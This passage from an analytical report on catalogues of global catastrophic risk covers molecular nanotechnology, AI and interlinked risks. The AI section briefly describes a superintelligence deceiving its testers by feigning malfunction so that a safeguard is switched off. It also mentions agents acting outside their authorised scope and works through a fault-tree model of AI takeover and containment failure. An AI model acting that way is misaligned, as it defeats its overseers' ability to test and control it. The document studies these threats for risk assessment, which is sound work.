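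An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a flat surface. The company's microscope reverses this. The probe has a flat tip made of silicon, and specially designed molecules stand on three legs on the surface below it. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. To place the carbon, the operators

1. apply a voltage that knocks off the iodine, which leaves the carbon highly reactive;
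2. line the molecule up with a chosen spot on the probe, with the voltage off;
3. bring the two together until the carbon bonds to the silicon;
4. pull them apart, so that the link between the carbon and the molecule breaks and the carbon stays behind.

The operators then move to a fresh molecule and repeat. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed nine pairs of atoms in an X and joined pairs into chains of four. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) placed carbon on bare silicon with less success. They also removed silicon atoms. Replacing one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortening the molecule's legs made removal completely reliable in their trials.

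| Operation | Source | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | Cowie and colleagues | 184 of 197 |
| Extend the second of two adjacent chains | Cowie and colleagues | 27 of 32 |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom, redesigned molecule | Blue and colleagues | 163 of 163 |

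Future Timeline (2026), a popular website, points out that the method avoids the old objection about fingers, because the carbon is part of the tool and never has to be picked up. That seems right for this molecule on this surface. A profile of one of the company's scientists in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* goes further, crediting the 2026 results with resolving a question of feasibility. The results show that people can build small structures by mechanically guided chemistry, but they do little to answer the National Academies' doubts about speed and error rates. None of the experiments built a working machine, let alone another microscope. The carbon experiments took place at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C. If each placement works 93% of the time and nobody can repair mistakes, the chance of nine correct placements in a row is about 52%, and of a hundred about 0.07%.

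The work does show that people are seriously pursuing Drexler's programme. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on the programme's theory for more than two decades, co-authored all three papers. The Canadian government helped to pay for the work. The US Department of Energy has also funded such research. Owen (2019), *Atomically Precise Manufacturing for 2D Designed Materials*, describes one of five coordinated projects under a programme that aimed at "automated, programmable, atomically precise manufacturing".

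### When it might arrive

In Open Philanthropy's review, Drexler and Phoenix suggested that a dangerous or transformative version of nanotechnology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three interviewees expected it to take longer. The decade has passed, but neither condition was met, so Drexler and Phoenix's forecast remains untested.

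Snodin's median date is 2110, assuming that the technology is feasible. He puts the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4% to 5%, most of which depends on AI. Without transformative AI, by which he means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, he guesses 1% to 2%. The rest is a product of three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is feasible) × 40% (AI then delivers it by 2040) ≈ 3%

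The first number would be higher for anyone who expects transformative AI sooner. At 50%, this route alone gives 10%. Snodin also thinks that weaker AI could speed up progress, mainly by modelling molecules, and cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. That would help the soft route most. The recent Canadian results came by the hard route, for which Blue and colleagues mention using machine learning to classify microscope images. Sorting images faster would be useful, but designing a factory would require far more.

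These figures estimate the chance that the technology arrives, but the likelihood column should give the chance of a catastrophe, which must be lower. They also make the Oxford survey's 10% chance of nanotechnology weapons killing a billion people by 2100 look high. If the technology has a 20% to 70% chance of being feasible, and a median arrival date of 2110 if it is, its chance of existing by 2100 is less than 10% at the low end and less than 35% at the high end. The survey's figure is impossible at the low end, and at the high end it implies that the technology, if it arrived by 2100, would have roughly a 30% chance of killing a billion people by then. Snodin's numbers are too rough to refute the survey, but the two are hard to reconcile.

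### Could it kill everyone?

Self-copying machines have the clearest route to human extinction. They could keep spreading after every government had collapsed, and if they could cross the sea, even people on remote islands would be no safer than anyone else. But the machines would have to copy themselves from whatever materials they found in the wild. Adam Marblestone, one of Open Philanthropy's interviewees, said that grey goo would require both self-replication and the ability to use general feedstock, and thought it unlikely to be a risk for decades. Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether such machines are feasible, how much molecular manufacturing would help anyone make them, and whether anyone would want to.

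Mass-produced weapons would not spread by themselves, so somebody would have to keep making and sending them until nobody was left. Few states would want that, and a group that did would face defenders with the same kind of factories. An arms race could end in an enormous war, but the war would probably stop when one side won or the factories were gone. Weapons and arms races therefore look much less likely to cause extinction than working replicators.

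No one has turned this reasoning into a usable estimate, so the probability of extinction is entered here as "unknown". Open Philanthropy, Umbrello and Baum, and Snodin all take the possibility of existential catastrophe seriously, but none gives a probability of extinction for any pathway. Snodin's closest figure is a 70% chance of "very dramatic" effects if the technology arrives within twenty years and before transformative AI, but that includes good effects. The 50% implied by the Oxford medians is based on a handful of opinions.

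### Why the row disappeared

Molecular manufacturing was at or near the top of the lists of 2002 and 2008. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) still had a chapter on nanotechnology. In 2020 Ord placed it under "other risks", and it is not among Sepasspour's eight most frequently mentioned risks.

New evidence explains little of this. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof that molecular manufacturing can or can't work. Snodin guessed that researchers had covered perhaps 10% of the distance to it in 35 years. Such slow progress is some reason to expect the danger later, but it isn't evidence about how severe the danger would be. If anything, the experiments of 2025 and 2026 point the other way.

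A loss of interest explains more. Umbrello and Baum describe how nanotechnology researchers played down molecular manufacturing in favour of more modest and achievable work. Some ethicists argued that even discussing it lent credibility to speculation and drew attention away from existing nanotechnology. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) found a literature dominated by older, speculative papers with little grounding in recent advances. In *May Newsletter*, Baum was struck by how little attention the subject got compared with AI. In 2022, Snodin estimated that people in the effective altruism movement who focus on the long-term future had been putting the equivalent of at most half a full-time researcher into it.

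Compilers may also leave nanotechnology out deliberately. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives reasons for waiting: it may be too early to influence the technology, and there will very probably be warning signs. Someone who expects transformative AI to arrive first has a further reason to omit nanotechnology, since AI could make today's plans obsolete. These are sensible reasons not to spend much money on the risk, but weaker reasons to drop its entry, because readers then can't tell whether the risk was examined and postponed or simply overlooked.

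The best case for dropping the row is that it contains almost no information. A number based on one person's unstable guesses may look as solid as the numbers beside it, so a planner might fund work on the wrong danger. Publicity could also do harm. Snodin worries that hype, especially about military uses, would speed up the technology. Detailed research on how to build it could be an information hazard.

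The case for keeping nanotechnology in the catalogue is stronger, provided that the entry makes clear how little anyone knows. Warning signs only help if someone is looking for them. 80,000 Hours lists the formation of commercial research groups as one such sign, and one group has existed for years. In 2017, Canadian Bank Note Company bought what became CBN Nano Technologies. Umbrello and Baum add that a technology is easiest to govern before institutions and careers depend on it, although this is also when people know least about it. A workable entry would take up one line and need no publicity. It might read "catastrophe by 2040: under 5%, higher if transformative AI comes soon; extinction odds unknown; confidence very low; review if a machine makes working parts for another machine".

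### Interventions

The proposals fall far short of the list for synthetic biology, and nobody has tested any of them on the technology they are meant for.

Design rules would make the machines themselves safer. Drexler suggests factories that can make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons, and he and Phoenix prefer systems that don't replicate themselves. Together, these restrictions would deal with accidents and most casual misuse. They would do little about a government that builds its own factory without them, or a thief who learns to remove them. No technical research agenda for safe molecular manufacturing existed when Open Philanthropy wrote about the subject.

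Monitoring takes few resources and makes sense whatever the probability is. Snodin proposes identifying the most important research groups, bottlenecks and breakthroughs in advance, so that observers know which results matter. Progress towards room-temperature operation, many devices working in parallel, or much longer sequences without an error would be more significant than another pattern of a few dozen atoms. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought that a close observer would be very unlikely to miss the approach of dangerous capabilities unless a government developed them in secret. Even then, Snodin expects informed people to notice when leading academics suddenly stop publishing.

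Governments could also reach agreements before the technology exists. Existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would cover some of what a nanofactory could make. For the rest, Umbrello and Baum suggest using the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons as a model, which campaigners pushed for before such weapons were widespread. States may be more willing to forgo a weapon that none of them has, but inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on small factories that use common materials. Open Philanthropy considered a large policy effort premature until there was more agreement on feasibility, and suggested expert meetings and feasibility studies first.

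Paying for the research itself is the most doubtful proposal. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would noticeably enlarge the field, and a funder with that much influence could steer it towards safer designs, but the funding would also bring the danger closer. Snodin prefers a planning exercise in which a few well-informed people assume that the technology will arrive in 2032, work out what they would do, and keep the plan in reserve.

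## Artificial intelligence as an entry

Companies already sell AI and improve it every few months, but nobody has built the superintelligence that worries people most. The AI row lists four pathways. People could lose control of systems with harmful goals, or misuse systems that work as intended. AI could turn a conflict or an accident into a global disaster. People could gradually lose their influence over the future.

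*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, because different measures address them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing decisions to AI is not enough to count as gradual loss of control, since the loss is not permanent while people can still replace the systems or change the rules.

### Sorting by who intends to kill

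*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by whether anyone intended them and, if so, who. It illustrates each of its five cases with a story.

| Who intends to kill | Story |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve |
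| States | Governments program drones to retaliate automatically, and a small border violation escalates into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its own government releases a disease and tries to bargain with the vaccine |
| Individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in a simulated world until it works |
| AI | Two AI systems take over the internet, win a war with human allies and later use the survivors as raw material |

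An intention to kill some people counts if almost everyone dies as a result. Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario in the first category that fits, to keep the cases distinct. A war that governments start and AI systems finish therefore belongs in the category for states, and the last category contains only killings that no human intended.

The catalogue sorts risks by what people would have to stop, so it would divide these stories differently. The company's disease would go under synthetic biology. The drone war would stay under AI if the drones kept fighting after their governments wanted peace. Sorting by intent is more useful for deciding whom to deter. The threat of punishment might restrain a government or a company, but it would do little against people who want everyone dead, and nothing against an economic process that nobody intends.

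The first and last cases are not clearly distinct. The AI systems in the last story seek people's bodies as material, much as the robot economy uses farmland, and killing people is not evidently a goal in itself. The stories also don't show how likely these outcomes are. Each story depends on a long series of particular events, so any one of them is very improbable even if its category is not.

### A list of 1,725 risks

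*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) contains a far longer list. Slattery and colleagues searched more than 17,000 articles, consulted experts, and extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI. They coded each risk, from plagiarism to pandemics, by its cause, as far as the original description allowed.

| Question | Share of risks |
| --- | --- |
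| What causes it? | AI system 42%, human decision 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Yes 35%, no 35%, the rest unclear |
| When does it occur? | After deployment 62%, before 13%, both or unclear 25% |

These percentages measure what authors write about. The original lists overlap, so a popular risk appears many times, and the 42% does not mean that AI systems cause 42% of the danger. The low share for risks before deployment may reflect a blind spot, since a system could do serious harm inside the company developing it.

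Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks into 24 kinds of harm. The average document covered only eight of them, and just 7% of documents covered the risks of many AI systems interacting. The repository is therefore a good check for missing pathways. But it does not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another, so it can't be used to fill in either probability column.

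Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to supply some of the missing ratings through a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of the 24 kinds of harm would cause a catastrophe within five years, both if organisations carried on as before and if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

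| Kind of harm | As before | With precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures can't go directly into the likelihood column. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert could give a high figure because they expect an expensive cyberattack, without expecting many deaths. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits the first two rows equally well. The experts also had no common list of precautions in mind, so the second column combines their views of many different policies.

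### The conditions for a takeover

Barrett and Baum, two of the researchers behind the four questions that structure the catalogue, analysed loss of control in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017). They drew a fault tree for a case in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. A first system, which they call a seed AI, designs a more intelligent one, which designs another, until the result is a superintelligence. The superintelligence then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world completely, and causes a global catastrophe by using that power.

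Six conditions must all hold:

1. A superintelligence can arise through self-improvement.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

Researchers disagree about whether the first condition is true. Some doubt that humans could ever build an AI as intelligent as themselves, or that such an AI could then build a superintelligence.

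A seed AI could take several forms. It could have roughly human abilities in every field, or it could be worse than people at most things but very good at AI research. It could also imitate part or all of a human brain. Copying a whole brain would require scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model, and running the model. If any of those steps proved impossible, the other forms of seed AI would still be possible.

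Containment has two barriers. One limits self-improvement, and the other prevents a finished superintelligence from taking over. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either barrier fails, but they go on to describe an AI that becomes superintelligent and then is not contained, which requires both to fail. The second version makes more sense, because a working second barrier would still protect people if the first failed. If each barrier had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails would be 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

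Researchers have proposed two main ways to make an AI's goals safe. One is to prove mathematically, before launch, that the goals will stay safe as the AI changes. The other is to guide the AI through reward and punishment as it develops, as parents raise a child. This would work only if the AI improved slowly enough for people to keep up. Either approach could fail because nobody tried it, the theory was wrong, the code contained a mistake or somebody sabotaged the work.

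Barrett and Baum could not tell whether different safety measures are alternatives or whether an AI needs all of them, so they marked two joints in the tree "AND/OR?". The answer could greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a seed AI has four safety measures, each with an independent 50% chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, if any one measure is enough, but 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, if all four are necessary.

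On the fifth condition, some authors expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative by itself. Others reply that almost any simple goal could be dangerous, as in Bostrom's example of the mathematical problem. On the sixth, Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive strategic advantage. Baum and Barrett, in their later summary of the tree, distinguish deterrence by people from deterrence by another AI, which might be more likely to succeed.

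Faster growth in AI capabilities during 2025 and 2026 is relevant mainly to the second condition, while agents acting outside their authorised scope are relevant to the third and fourth. This evidence is indirect, because none of those agents was a superintelligence, and it doesn't settle whether self-improvement could produce one. There is no comparable evidence about the last two conditions, which concern how a superintelligence would behave.

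### Changing one condition

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities, because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. The invented figures below show how the calculation would work. Each probability applies only if all the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Invented probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence is possible | 80% | 80% |
| People build a seed AI this century | 50% | 40% |
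| Containment fails | 50% | 20% |
| People fail to make its goals safe | 40% | 8% |
| It does not make its own goals safe | 80% | 6.4% |
| Nothing deters it | 90% | 5.8% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the likelihood of a catastrophe by this route. Halving any one of them halves that likelihood, to 2.9%. But cutting a probability by ten percentage points helps more when it is already low. Lowering the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 30% reduces the likelihood of catastrophe to 4.3%, while lowering the probability of the last condition from 90% to 80% reduces it only to 5.1%.

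Fault trees can also show how many routes a measure blocks. Analysts look for minimal cut sets, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as the smallest combinations of failures that bring about the final failure. In this tree, every such combination includes all six conditions, each met in a particular way. A perfect containment method would therefore block every route, while a ban on copying human brains would block only the routes that begin with a copied brain.

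### When the conditions depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated given the earlier conditions. Suppose developers are equally likely to race each other or take care, and that this affects both containment and goals.

| Case | Containment fails | Goals are unsafe | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers race | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Developers take care | 10% | 10% | 1% |
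| Average | 50% | 40% | 32% |

The chance that containment fails and the AI also has unsafe goals is 32%. Failed containment is a sign that developers were probably racing, which raises the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 64%. Multiplying one expert's 50% for failed containment by another's 40% for unsafe goals would give only 20%, because it ignores this link. Correcting for it raises the total for the whole tree from 5.8% to 9.2%.

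Treating related risks as independent can also make a total too high. The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 kinds of harm at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 18 risks of exactly 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if the same circumstances caused all of them, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

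A Bayesian network could include the race as a common cause, but such calculations are still unusual in the field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that work on catastrophic AI typically expresses uncertainty through narrative or a range of scenarios, without explicit probabilities.

Even if well calibrated, this tree would cover only one pathway. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, because people could misuse a system with very little autonomy. An event tree would suit misuse better. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that an event tree starts from a single event, such as the theft of a dangerous model, and works forward to the possible outcomes.

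### Would anyone survive?

The argument for high extinction odds is that food reserves and remote shelters help people outlast a disaster that ends, but would do little against an AI with a lasting reason to take the land and energy the survivors needed. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), Barrett and Baum write that without adequate safety mechanisms a superintelligence "may even be likely to cause human extinction".

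*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a forum essay, compares a misaligned superintelligence to the European powers that divided Africa among themselves and treated its societies as raw material for their plans. It also cites invasive species that started small and overran islands. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, AI systems at first keep the survivors comfortable, and kill them only after building an economy that no longer needs human workers.

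These comparisons are better evidence for a loss of control than for extinction. Colonial rule killed enormous numbers of people, but the population of Africa survived it. A superintelligence might be more thorough, but that is the point in dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some may adapt even after a severe disaster. They also deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist being stopped. Extra resources would help with many goals, but whether a system tried to acquire them would depend on its design and the limits placed on it.

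Much therefore depends on the AI's goal. An AI that could always use more matter and energy would have a reason to kill everyone, while an AI with a limited task might stop short of that once people could no longer interfere. Nobody knows which kind is more likely, and forecasters who debated the risk of extinction from AI for months barely narrowed their disagreement.

The odds also depend on which event is counted as the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. If a table instead counted every takeover as a catastrophe, the likelihood of catastrophe would be higher, but the odds of extinction given a catastrophe would be lower, because some takeovers would leave people alive and well.

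The other pathways probably have lower odds of extinction. A war between automated armies could kill billions, but it might end when the factories and power stations were gone. Misuse of AI is as deadly as the weapon people make with it, and much of that risk belongs in other rows. A gradual loss of human influence might never kill anyone. Critch and Tsimerman's story of vanishing farmland shows how it could, so its extinction odds are not zero, but most of its harm belongs in the column for catastrophes people survive.

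### Interventions

The main measures act on different conditions in the tree.

| Measure | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer design and alignment research | Safe goals | Active research, but no proven method for a superintelligence |
| Evaluation before release | Containment | Usual at leading developers, for selected dangers |
| Limits on the pace of development | Building a seed AI | Largely voluntary |
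| Liability and audit | Containment and safe goals, through incentives | At an early stage or absent |

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It addresses the fourth condition directly and could also reveal whether an AI needs every safety measure or only one. The experts in the Delphi study thought that practical precautions would roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals. Their opinion was about precautions in general over five years, so it is weak evidence of whether any particular technique would work on a superintelligence.

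Testing lets developers find dangerous abilities before they release a system to the public or connect it to important equipment. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the safety frameworks of leading companies generally include such tests, and an industry body has agreed on three areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Risk management is less developed among the businesses that build on these models.

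Testing could fail to contain a superintelligence in two ways. The superintelligence might deceive its testers, for example by pretending to malfunction so that they switch off a safeguard. A test before release could also come too late, because self-improvement might begin inside the developer's laboratory. Barrett and Baum therefore also propose boards that review risky projects and can stop them or cut their funding, as American health officials do with some biomedical research. A national board could not control work abroad, and any board could miss a secret project.

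Slowing development would give researchers more time to make goals safe, but it could make containment harder. Barrett and Baum cite the argument that a seed AI built earlier would improve itself more slowly because its hardware and software would be weaker. In the invented example, if a delay lowers the chance of unsafe goals from 40% to 30% but raises the chance of failed containment from 50% to 60%, the total falls from 5.8% to 5.2%. If the chance of failed containment rises to 70% instead, the total increases to 6.0%. A delay is therefore much more valuable if people spend the time on safety and limit the build-up of computing power.

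Competition makes any such limit hard to keep. A developer that slows down bears all the losses from doing so but shares the benefit with everyone. Saeri and colleagues point out that most current legislation operates within countries, although developers compete across borders.

Liability and audit could change those incentives. In the Delphi study, experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose systems, but judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because those making the decisions do not bear most of the harm. Other dangerous industries address the problem through enforceable standards and legal liability, but Saeri and colleagues found such mechanisms "nascent or absent" for AI.

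Nobody could sue a company after human extinction, and damages for a global catastrophe would far exceed what any company could pay. Liability could therefore deter developers only if it applied to smaller accidents with similar causes, or if compulsory insurance charged them for risky behaviour in advance. Slattery and colleagues suggest that auditors use their 24 kinds of harm as a checklist. Without ratings for each harm, however, a company could do well on most of the list while neglecting the few items that might kill millions of people.

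Misuse and the gradual loss of human influence need measures that the fault tree leaves out. To reduce misuse, developers can check who their customers are, watch for malicious use and protect their models from theft. The most useful protection against a gradual loss of influence is the practical ability to take decisions back from AI, which requires people who still know how to do the work and institutions with the power to replace the AI.

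## When one risk feeds or blocks another

A nuclear war would make a later pandemic far more dangerous by destroying hospitals and vaccine factories. The chance of extinction from synthetic biology therefore depends partly on the risk of nuclear war. Rating each risk separately misses this, and so does adding the risks up as if they were independent.

### How the entries depend on each other

Some catastrophes become more likely together because they share a cause, even if none of them causes the others. When governments distrust each other, they have more reason to develop biological weapons, to keep missiles ready for launch and to use AI in their militaries before it is safe.

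One technology can also help people build another. AI might help a terrorist design a pathogen. Most of the probability Snodin assigns to molecular manufacturing by 2040 depends on AI. A nanofactory could also make faster computers, which would speed up AI.

A catastrophe can weaken people's defences against the next one. Suppose governments cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so planes have to keep replacing them. If a pandemic grounded the planes, most of the warming the particles had prevented would arrive within a decade or two, while survivors were still trying to restore their food supply.

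Links between risks can also be protective. AI could speed up vaccine design and outbreak detection. Even a catastrophe can lower another risk. For example, a war that destroyed the world's chip factories would postpone superintelligence.

### Two invented risks

In this invented example, catastrophes A and B each have a 20% chance of happening this century. The chance of extinction is 1% if only one happens and 20% if both do, because each leaves people less able to survive the other. The table shows what happens under four assumptions about how A and B are related, and the benefit of removing A.

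| Relation | Both happen | At least one | At least one, without A | Extinction | Extinction, without A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 4% | 36% | 20% | 1.12% | 0.20% |
| Shared cause | 12% | 28% | 20% | 2.56% | 0.20% |
| A triggers B | 12% | 28% | 10% | 2.56% | 0.10% |
| A blocks B | 0% | 40% | 25% | 0.40% | 0.25% |

In the shared-cause version, tension between states is high in one possible century out of three. Each catastrophe has a 60% chance in a tense century and no chance in a calm one. Where A triggers B, the chance of B is 60% after A and 10% otherwise. Where A blocks B, the chance of B is zero after A and 25% otherwise. A and B each have an overall chance of 20% in all four versions, so a likelihood column would be identical in all four.

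A shared cause lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 36% to 28%, because the disasters more often fall in the same century. But it triples the chance of both and more than doubles the risk of extinction. For a planner who wants to avoid any catastrophe, a shared cause halves the benefit of removing A, from 16 percentage points to 8. For a planner who wants to avoid extinction, it raises the benefit from 0.92 points to 2.36.

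The shared-cause and trigger rows have identical probabilities before anyone acts, but removing A lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by 8 points in the shared-cause case and 18 in the trigger case. A planner therefore needs to know what causes what, because even perfect knowledge of how often A and B occur together would not show which case applies.

Dependence also makes it harder to multiply each risk's likelihood by its odds of causing extinction. With a shared cause, B accompanies A 60% of the time, so the odds of extinction given A are 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%. If the rows for A and B both used that figure, they would count the double catastrophe twice and add up to 4.96%, almost twice the true total. The experts who rate A and B should therefore leave the double catastrophe to the row for combined shocks.

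### Rivalry between states

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use a diagram to trace shared causes of existential risks. They borrow Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a condition that may not itself destroy humanity's potential but makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to it. A war between great powers is the usual example. The arrows in the diagram run from current and near-term AI, through its effects on states, companies and the public, to known sources of existential risk. None of these paths requires AI with general human abilities.

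The most important ways one risk feeds another involve rivalry between states. An AI arms race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. If the race became military, it could increase the chance of a nuclear first strike, and some states might respond to the tension by developing biological weapons. Governments would also have less money and attention for other dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count five of their six sources of risk as affected by tension between states, and only one, a lasting repressive regime, as affected by AI surveillance.

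Social media is another common cause. Recommendation systems that spread falsehoods make it harder to persuade people to accept vaccines or quarantine, and harder to reach agreement on climate change.

Counting arrows is a crude way to rank causes, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge, because it ignores how strong each effect is. A strong effect on one large risk could matter more than weak effects on five. An arrow may also represent an effect that is possible but unlikely. According to RAND's description, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by its researchers, reaches this sort of conclusion about one of the main links, from AI to war.

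### What a survey of links can show

The United Nations collected opinions on such links for its *Global Risk Report* of September 2026. It surveyed 1,300 people from government, business, civil society, universities and international organisations in 155 countries. They rated how likely and severe each of 28 risks was, how soon it might happen and how ready international institutions were to deal with it, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

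The survey identified 705 connections between risks, and the strongest was between geopolitical tension and large-scale war (allAfrica, 2026). Respondents thought that shortages of natural resources, economic fragmentation, misinformation and weakening international institutions all increased geopolitical tension. This fits Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's emphasis on rivalry, although both are opinions rather than measurements of the effect.

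Twenty-eight risks form only 378 pairs, so the UN must have counted the two directions separately to reach 705 links. That makes 28 × 27 = 756 possible links, of which the survey found 93%. If almost every risk is linked to almost every other, only the strengths of the links can help a planner choose between them.

The strength of a link can also reflect how many people thought of it rather than how large its effect would be. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026 Appendix B* (2026) describes a similar survey. Each respondent sees ten risks chosen at random from a list of 33 and, for each one, selects up to five others it would be likely to trigger. The Forum's map leaves out connections that fewer than 25% of respondents named. The question asks only what a risk would trigger, so the map cannot show when a technology protects against another danger.

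The UN's figures on timing need similar care because they are shares of respondents, not probabilities. In the survey, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% expected one within seven years. If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, perhaps nobody would have said they expected a war, and the figure would have been zero.

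Perceptions of a risk can also change when the danger has not. Between the UN surveys of 2024 and 2026, AI and other frontier technologies rose five places to 12th in importance, while biological threats and pandemics each fell eight places, to 19th and 20th, according to Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026). Yet anyone who thinks AI has become more dangerous has some reason to worry more about engineered diseases, since AI could help create them. The most likely explanation for the fall is that memories of Covid-19 have faded. The rankings "measure perceptions of risk", according to the UN report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026).

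Such a survey can help find links that experts should examine and predict which ones governments will notice. The respondents ranked the international system's preparedness for AI 24th out of 28, which matters because many of them work in the institutions concerned. But the survey can't provide the conditional probabilities in the table of A and B.

### AI help with biological weapons

AI might help someone make a biological weapon by explaining published methods, solving laboratory problems or designing a pathogen with new properties. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called this danger speculative in 2022, though they thought AI's success in predicting protein shapes showed how powerful such tools could become. The difficulty since then has been finding out whether people who can get good answers from an AI can also carry out the physical laboratory work.

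In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some of the 153 participants could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

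The two percentages represent about four and five people, so few that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The trial does show that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about a determined group with a year to practise, or about later models, which are considerably more capable.

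The trial also provides no evidence about experts, who need different help. Novices lack manual skill and the judgement to see why an experiment has failed, whereas experts have both and might want ideas for making a pathogen spread more easily or escape existing vaccines. Novices far outnumber experts, but an expert could make a more harmful pathogen.

A catalogue should separate the risk from novices and the risk from experts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that this century 200 novices try to make a known pathogen, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five experts try to make a new one, each with a 2% chance. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 from the novices and 0.1 from the experts. If AI doubles everyone's chance of success, the novices add more to the catalogue's likelihood column. But if a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction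 with the known pathogen and a 1% chance with the new one, the novices add about 0.002 percentage points to the risk of extinction and the experts add about 0.1, fifty times as much.

AI developers make a similar distinction in the thresholds they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The "Critical" level includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

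These judgements can't go straight into the table, because each developer assesses its own models and has a commercial interest in the result. A capability threshold also doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use the capability to kill people. Anyone who tried would still have to get past the model's safeguards and the screening of DNA orders before they could release a pathogen. For now, we can record in the biology row that AI probably raises the risk, that the only figures from a randomised trial concern novices, and that help for experts could matter more for extinction.

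### RAND's study of extinction

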